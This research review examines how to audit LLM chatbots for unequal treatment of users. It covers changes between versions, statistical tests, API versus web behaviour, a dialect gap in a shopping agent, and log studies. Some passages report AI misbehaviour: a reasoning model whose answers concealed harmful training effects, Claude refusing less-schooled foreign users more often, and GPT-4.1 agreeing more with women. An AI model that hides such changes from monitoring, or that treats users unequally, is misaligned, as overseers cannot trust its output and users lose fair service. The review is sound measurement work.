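Training is the most obvious reason results change between versions, because developers train each new model on different data and different ratings of its answers. Refusal policy can also change a result, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In the bio experiment, Claude's refusal rate was about 7 points higher for foreign users with little schooling than for well-educated ones, and every refusal lowered its accuracy score. If a later version refused both groups equally and answered the extra questions correctly, the accuracy gap would shrink by about 7 points.

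Many newer models also reason before they answer. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had changed the model even when its answers with reasoning showed little of the change.

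Reasoning might also hide a persona effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, a small rating advantage for Black job applicants almost vanished, although the confidence intervals overlapped. With a bio, reasoning could instead enlarge the effect by giving a model more chance to use irrelevant details, since Fang and colleagues found that reasoning models gave user profiles too much weight. A re-run should therefore test models with reasoning on and off.

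Companies can also change a chatbot without changing its model, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or adding a filter. Facchini found that Anthropic had redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. In other cases, the model changes but its old name still works. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed the switch in its changelog rather than in the model's replies.

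Researchers can lose the ability to repeat a test when a model is retired. By the time of Facchini's second audit, Google and Mistral had shut down the models from the first, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Anyone who has the weights can still run Llama 3 8B, so that part of the bio experiment remains repeatable. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but that does not by itself give outside researchers access.

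### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a researcher repeats the bio experiment on a new model with the 817 TruthfulQA questions and finds a smaller gap between two personas. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result. At an accuracy of about 80%, the calculation is:

standard error of one accuracy = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 817) ≈ 1.4 points

standard error of the gap between two personas ≈ √2 × 1.4 ≈ 2.0 points

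standard error of the change in that gap between versions ≈ √2 × 2.0 ≈ 2.8 points

The error grows at each step because every subtraction combines the noise of two measurements. By the usual 5% standard, a change in the gap must exceed about 5.5 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be statistically significant. A true change of 5.5 points would pass this test only half the time. The true change would have to be nearly 8 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

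In the matched bios, Claude 3 Opus scored lower on TruthfulQA when the user had less schooling, by 11.1 points for Iranian users and 2.4 points for American users. If a new model had no gap for either group, the improvement would be clear for Iranian users but indistinguishable from noise for American users.

Pairing the answers by question makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for a model no matter who asks. For illustration, suppose switching personas changes whether the answer is correct on 65 of the 817 questions. Only those 65 can contribute to the gap, so its standard error is about √65 ÷ 817, or 1.0 point instead of 2.0. If the affected questions in the old and new versions are unrelated, a change in the gap becomes detectable at about 2.7 points instead of 5.5. Pairing requires the old model's answer to every question,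 which published averages don't include.

Comparing only the size of the gaps in two model versions, and not their direction, can underestimate how much unequal treatment has changed. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines this problem in models that make yes-or-no predictions. In one example, the old model treats two groups equally and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured increase averages only 3.05 points. This happens because chance produces small gaps in the old model's results, and they can't cancel out when their direction is ignored. Averaging ten such audits reduces the random variation in the estimate but not this bias.

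Keeping the plus or minus sign avoids this bias. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's results separately, because a gap can close when the better-served group starts to get worse answers.

The question-based calculation leaves out other sources of uncertainty, including variation between runs of an unchanged model, which Kaplan recommends measuring first. Facchini did something similar by repeating the audit after five weeks. GPT-4.1's elite premium barely changed, which makes its larger change over the year more credible. But Claude Fable 5.1's premium nearly doubled in euros over the same five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. Without a repeat on the same day, it's hard to say whether the model had changed or gives unstable answers.

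The choice of bios adds uncertainty too. If Alexei is the only user with little schooling and limited English, thousands of questions can give a precise estimate of how a model treats Alexei, but they can't establish how it treats other people like him. For example, Facchini found a significant fall in GPT-4.1's elite premium when treating every reply as independent (p = 0.029 after correction), but not when grouping the replies by founder name (p = 0.585).

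Old questions may become too easy for newer models, as the SciQ questions nearly were for Claude 3 Opus. If a newer model gets nearly all of them right for every persona, the accuracy gap between personas will disappear from this test but could persist on harder questions. A re-run should keep the original questions for comparison and add new ones that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### What an old result still supports

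The bio experiment remains good evidence that a commercial model can withhold answers from some users while giving them to others. Claude 3 Opus did so after its developer had trained it for public use, so its successors are worth checking for the same fault. The experiment's figures for refusals and condescending language describe one model from 2024, and it would be a mistake to quote them as current rates.

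A null result for one model version is also weak evidence about later versions. GPT-4 showed no significant differences with the matched bios, but GPT-5.6 Sol may use a bio differently.

Facchini distinguishes biases shared by a whole class of models from those specific to a single model. The elite premium seems to be the first kind, because it recurred across developers and versions. The largest losses in the matched bios look more like the second, since Claude had them and GPT-4 did not. A fault that is severe in one model and almost absent from a contemporary may well have disappeared in a later release, but only a new test can show whether it did.

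## Evidence from real users of deployed chatbots

Researchers can make a persona swap more realistic by using real requests, real users who type in their own words, or the deployed product instead of the bare model. No published study appears to have done all three and also compared how well the chatbot served different groups. The closest studies each keep something artificial, which limits how far they can confirm or contradict the persona-swap results.

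### Swapping names in real ChatGPT requests

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In a study posted in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, researchers at OpenAI used this feature to run a persona swap on requests from real users. They had a model answer the first message of a stored conversation several times, changing only the user's stored name. The names suggested a man or a woman, and an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White user. The study covered six of OpenAI's models and 66 kinds of task.

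To avoid reading private chats, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers for two names, judge whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype, and report only overall figures and patterns. People then checked its judgements on public conversations and agreed more than 90% of the time about gender, but less often about race.

The overall quality of the answers did not differ by the gender or race a name suggested. Averaged over all tasks, harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. They were most common when users asked for a story, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the most. For the newer models, the rate was below 1% on every task. In one example, a user asked for simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's.

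These low rates fit the results of Weeber and colleagues, who found almost no differences between groups when the cue was a name in the system prompt. The rates are much weaker evidence about Alexei, because the researchers did not vary the user's schooling or English.

Using real requests ensures that the test questions are ones people ask, but the swap is still artificial. Changing the name leaves the writer's spelling, dialect and topic the same, so the study can't detect a difference in treatment caused by any of those. It also can't show what happens later in a conversation. As in other name swaps, finding no difference may mean only that the model didn't infer the group from the name.

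OpenAI was also studying its own product, and used its own model, GPT-4o, as the judge. The test would miss any stereotype that GPT-4o failed to recognise. Outside researchers can't repeat the test because the chats are private, though for the same reason only OpenAI could have run it on them.

### Answers from users' own accounts

Outside researchers can ask users to run the test. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and sent back the answers. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four were test questions about science or ethics. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash,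 through the API (the interface for programmers), where the model has no memory of the user.

Answers from real users' accounts varied far more than those from the API. When the prompt asked for five companies the user might like, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one science question, the accounts produced all four answer options, so some of the extra variety consisted of mistakes. The researchers chose the test questions because the models already answered them inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how often users get wrong answers in general.

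Wang, Ho and Koyejo then tried to reproduce this variety with simulated users. Before each prompt, they placed a random conversation from a public collection, the public conversation most relevant to the prompt, or a written profile. Only the profiles produced as much variety as the real accounts, and they tended to produce more.

This is limited support for using bios, because the profiles matched only the amount of variety. Each profile combined a random description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, with five random statements, such as "I have eight grandchildren". The comparison didn't test whether a real person with that background would get the same answers.

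Varied answers also don't show that a chatbot treats groups differently. If ChatGPT recommends Tesla to 35% of Black users and 35% of White users, its answers vary a lot between people but not between groups. The difference between groups would be as large as possible if it recommended Tesla to every White user and Patagonia to every Black user, even though the answers within each group would be identical.

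Wang, Beeghly and colleagues do compare the groups in *Personalization Double Binds*, apparently using the answers of the same 800 people. They found very little personalisation by race or gender. The clearest exception was haircut suggestions, which differed for men and women, as most of them would presumably want. Credit card recommendations may also have differed by gender, which could raise legal questions about discrimination.

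The dating app recommendations suggest that the chatbots used some information from the accounts, but not very accurately. ChatGPT recommended an app for queer people to 14 of the 77 queer participants, but never through the API. Yet only 2 of the 60 people to whom it recommended Grindr, an app mainly for queer men, identified as queer men. Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly found that models were poor at inferring most traits from a conversation.

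Wang, Beeghly and colleagues conclude that studies with synthetic users misrepresent how much personalisation happens in practice. Their results for race and gender support the suspicion that explicit cues exaggerate personalisation. But the study is too small to rule out modest gaps between groups. With about 200 Black and 200 White users per chatbot, if 35% of people receive a recommendation, the difference between the two groups' rates would have to be about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant.

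The participants may not be typical users. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, and some of the others said they were reluctant to create an account or log in. Anyone who opened an account for the study would have had no history for the chatbot to use. The researchers also told everyone to turn personalisation on, which could have made responses more personalised than usual for some participants. The survey asked about race, gender, sexual orientation and age but not about education or first language, so it can't be used to test the main findings from the bios.

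### The bare model and the deployed product

Memory is only one difference between a user's account and the API. A deployed product also adds standing instructions, filters and tools, and may send a request to a different version of the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the effect of these differences with memory turned off. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the website and the API. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and the BBQ stereotype test.

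Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the API. The websites were also less consistent, with two runs of the same question both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. This suggests that a little of the variety in users' accounts came from the product rather than from anything about the user, although the 2-point difference is far too small to explain the Tesla result.

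Which model looked less biased could depend on whether the test used the API or the website. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). The test used only 200 BBQ questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the website by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but hardly changed the typical difference in accuracy between them, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points regardless of direction. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference either. Some of it may be because the companies run different versions of a model on the API and the website, which outsiders can't check.

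The product can make a much larger difference in sensitive conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller, and the chat interface behaved slightly worse overall. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, and it also found no consistent direction in the differences between the API and the web. Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and close to zero on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

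None of these three studies compared groups of users. If a product lowers accuracy by 3 points for everyone, the gap between two groups will be the same as in the bare model. But a filter that reacts to certain subjects or phrases could affect one group more than another. A persona-swap experiment run through the API would miss a disparity that the filter creates, and could show one that the filter removes.

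### A shopping task with speakers of two dialects

The clearest evidence of a gap between groups of real people comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Participants typed requests to a GPT-4o agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer, in a fictional online shop. One task was to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. Each participant received written instructions for 4 of 18 tasks and could phrase the requests naturally. A task counted as a success only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the orders and gave the user all the required information.

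The American participants were White people who said they mostly used SAE and Black people who said they mostly used AAVE. Each combination of dialect and age group had about 40 people, except that the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over.

| Age | Success, SAE speakers | Success, AAVE speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
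| 55 or over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 points |

The overall gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI, frequency of AI use and task difficulty. SAE speakers' adjusted odds of success were about 1.8 times those of AAVE speakers. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but its size in that group is uncertain because few of them spoke AAVE.

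The researchers replaced names with codes such as "User b63", and the task instructions did not mention race, so the gap didn't depend on a name or a stated identity. This matters for the debate about external validity because it shows that groups can get unequal results without any of the explicit cues that persona swaps often use.

The cause of the gap is much less clear. The agent may have misunderstood AAVE or inferred something about the writer, or the two groups may have approached the tasks differently. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as choosing the wrong product, in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25.2% of SAE speakers' tasks. Either a misunderstanding or an incomplete request could cause such an error. The two groups' conversations had almost the same number of turns and words per message.

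Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the agent and most of the rest to both. They did not break these figures down by dialect, so we can't tell from them whether AAVE speakers made more mistakes or the agent served them worse. Even a user's mistake is partly a design problem, since a better assistant might have noticed that something was missing and asked for it.

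The comparison can't separate dialect from race either, because every AAVE speaker was Black and every SAE speaker was White. The study also relied on people's own descriptions of their everyday English. Someone who speaks AAVE at home might write to a shop in something close to SAE, especially when the on-screen instructions are in standard English.

The result is in the same direction as the reasoning gap Yang found by rewriting problems in AAVE. Rewriting the participants' own AAVE messages in SAE and rerunning the agent would help show whether wording explains this gap.

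The participants were real people, but the shop and its customers' problems were fictional, and GPT-4o ran on a page the researchers had built. Tests of commercial assistants are rarer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues mention one by Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), who developed a method for finding dialect-based differences in service and used an Amazon chatbot as their case study.

### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

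Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often test an agent by having another language model play the user. Seshadri and colleagues used their data to check how well this method works. They sorted the 18 tasks into six levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated user, then compared those success rates with the rates for real people. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with simulated users and 40% of the time with people, the error at that level is 20 points.

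The simulated users' average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The researchers also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Within that age group, the average error was 18.9 points for both AAVE speakers and Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans and 13.0 for SAE speakers. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

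Part of the error is probably noise, because each task's difficulty level is based on only five runs. If simulated users would complete a task 20% of the time in the long run, they will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. The task's success rate is then recorded as 0%, so people seem to do better than the simulation even if they don't. But the tasks for all the American participants came from the same set of 18, so this noise doesn't readily explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

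The simulated users also asked questions more often than people did (in 18.8% of messages versus 9.8%) and used polite phrases such as "please" more often (39.2% versus 19.9%). When the researchers told the simulated users to be less polite, the error fell for AAVE speakers and rose for SAE speakers.

In a further test that resembled a persona swap, the researchers gave the simulated user a typical name and a city, such as "Ramesh" from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. The conversations contained no obvious national features of language or culture. Stating an identity therefore did not reliably make a model write like the people it was supposed to represent, so replacing human participants with such simulated users could hide the differences that a fairness test is meant to detect.

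### Records of conversations

Logs of past conversations avoid the need for invented tasks. No published log study appears to compare the quality of answers by users' education or first language, although these traits had the largest penalties in the bio experiment. The closest work, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), is about emotional support. Chu, Wu and colleagues analysed 145 conversations donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, and 386 that 110 participants had with GPT-4.1 over four weeks. They labelled each reply by type, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with the user's belief.

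When users described distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question if they had reported high levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study. When users expressed a belief, it was 19 percentage points more likely to agree with women than with men. The researchers treat both results as exploratory because some of the groups were small.

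Only five differences between groups of users or conversations remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and all five involved the content of the conversation rather than the user's traits. This fits the evidence from conversation histories that topic affects answers more than the user's group does. For instance, GPT-4.1 was warmer in emotional-support conversations, even when the user's latest message was not about a problem.

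The differences don't clearly amount to better or worse service. The chatbot may have asked distressed people fewer follow-up questions because it was less attentive to them, or because they had already explained more. Chu and colleagues consider the questions valuable because they keep users working through a problem, but didn't measure whether users who were asked fewer ended up worse off.

### What observation adds to a swap

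Observing real users captures the whole gap between groups, including the effects of cues that no researcher thought to test. But everything about the users differs at once, so observation can't identify the cause, whereas a persona swap isolates a cause without showing how common it is. The studies of real users fall at different points between the two:

| Study | Requests | System | What differs between the groups compared |
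|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written by users | OpenAI's models with a stored name | The name only |
| Wang, Beeghly and colleagues | Supplied by the researchers | Users' own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts | Everything stored in the account |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Supplied tasks in participants' own words | GPT-4o on the researchers' page | Everything about how people write and act |
| Chu and colleagues | Written by users | Two companion apps, and GPT-4.1 with memory | Everything about the user and the conversation |

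The 11.2-point gap in the shopping study shows that observation alone may not reveal the cause of a difference. A developer who knew only that figure couldn't tell whether to train the model on more AAVE, make it ask more questions, or look for prejudice.

Researchers could combine observation with swaps by starting from real logs. They would first measure the gap between groups in the original conversations, then change one cue at a time, for example by correcting the spelling or deleting a stored fact, and have the model answer again. How much the gap shrinks would indicate how much that cue contributes to it among the product's users. OpenAI's study did the second step for names. Researchers would need to be careful with long conversations, because a different early answer might have led the user to write something else.

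Judging the logs is harder than marking a multiple-choice test because a rater has to decide what a good answer to each request would have been, without knowing the user's group. Someone also has to decide which of the two groups' requests are similar enough to compare.

### The data that researchers lack

The main obstacle to such a study is access. Outside researchers would need the conversations, which companies hold, and the users' schooling and first language, which a company may never have asked about. They would also need the full input the model received, including memory and standing instructions, because a conversation alone doesn't reveal why the model answered as it did. Finally, they would need a way to rerun requests with one part of that input changed.

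Testing a product from outside provides none of this and is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours, and they warn that companies' terms of service may forbid automated testing. Wang, Ho and Koyejo call on companies to explain how their personalisation works and to share anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same overall distribution of traits. Synthetic profiles would protect privacy better, but outsiders would have to trust the company's claim that they resemble real users.

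Users can also supply their own records. European data protection law gives people the right to obtain the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, along with survey answers about their demographics and chatbot use. A similar project could ask about schooling and first language. But people willing to request and upload their data may be unusually confident with technology, so the people most like Alexei could be the hardest to recruit.

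Privacy limits what researchers can share even when users consent. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues published the recommendations that participants received but withheld most of the full answers, because the chatbots often cited personal details to justify a recommendation. Those explanations could help show other researchers which cues a deployed chatbot uses.
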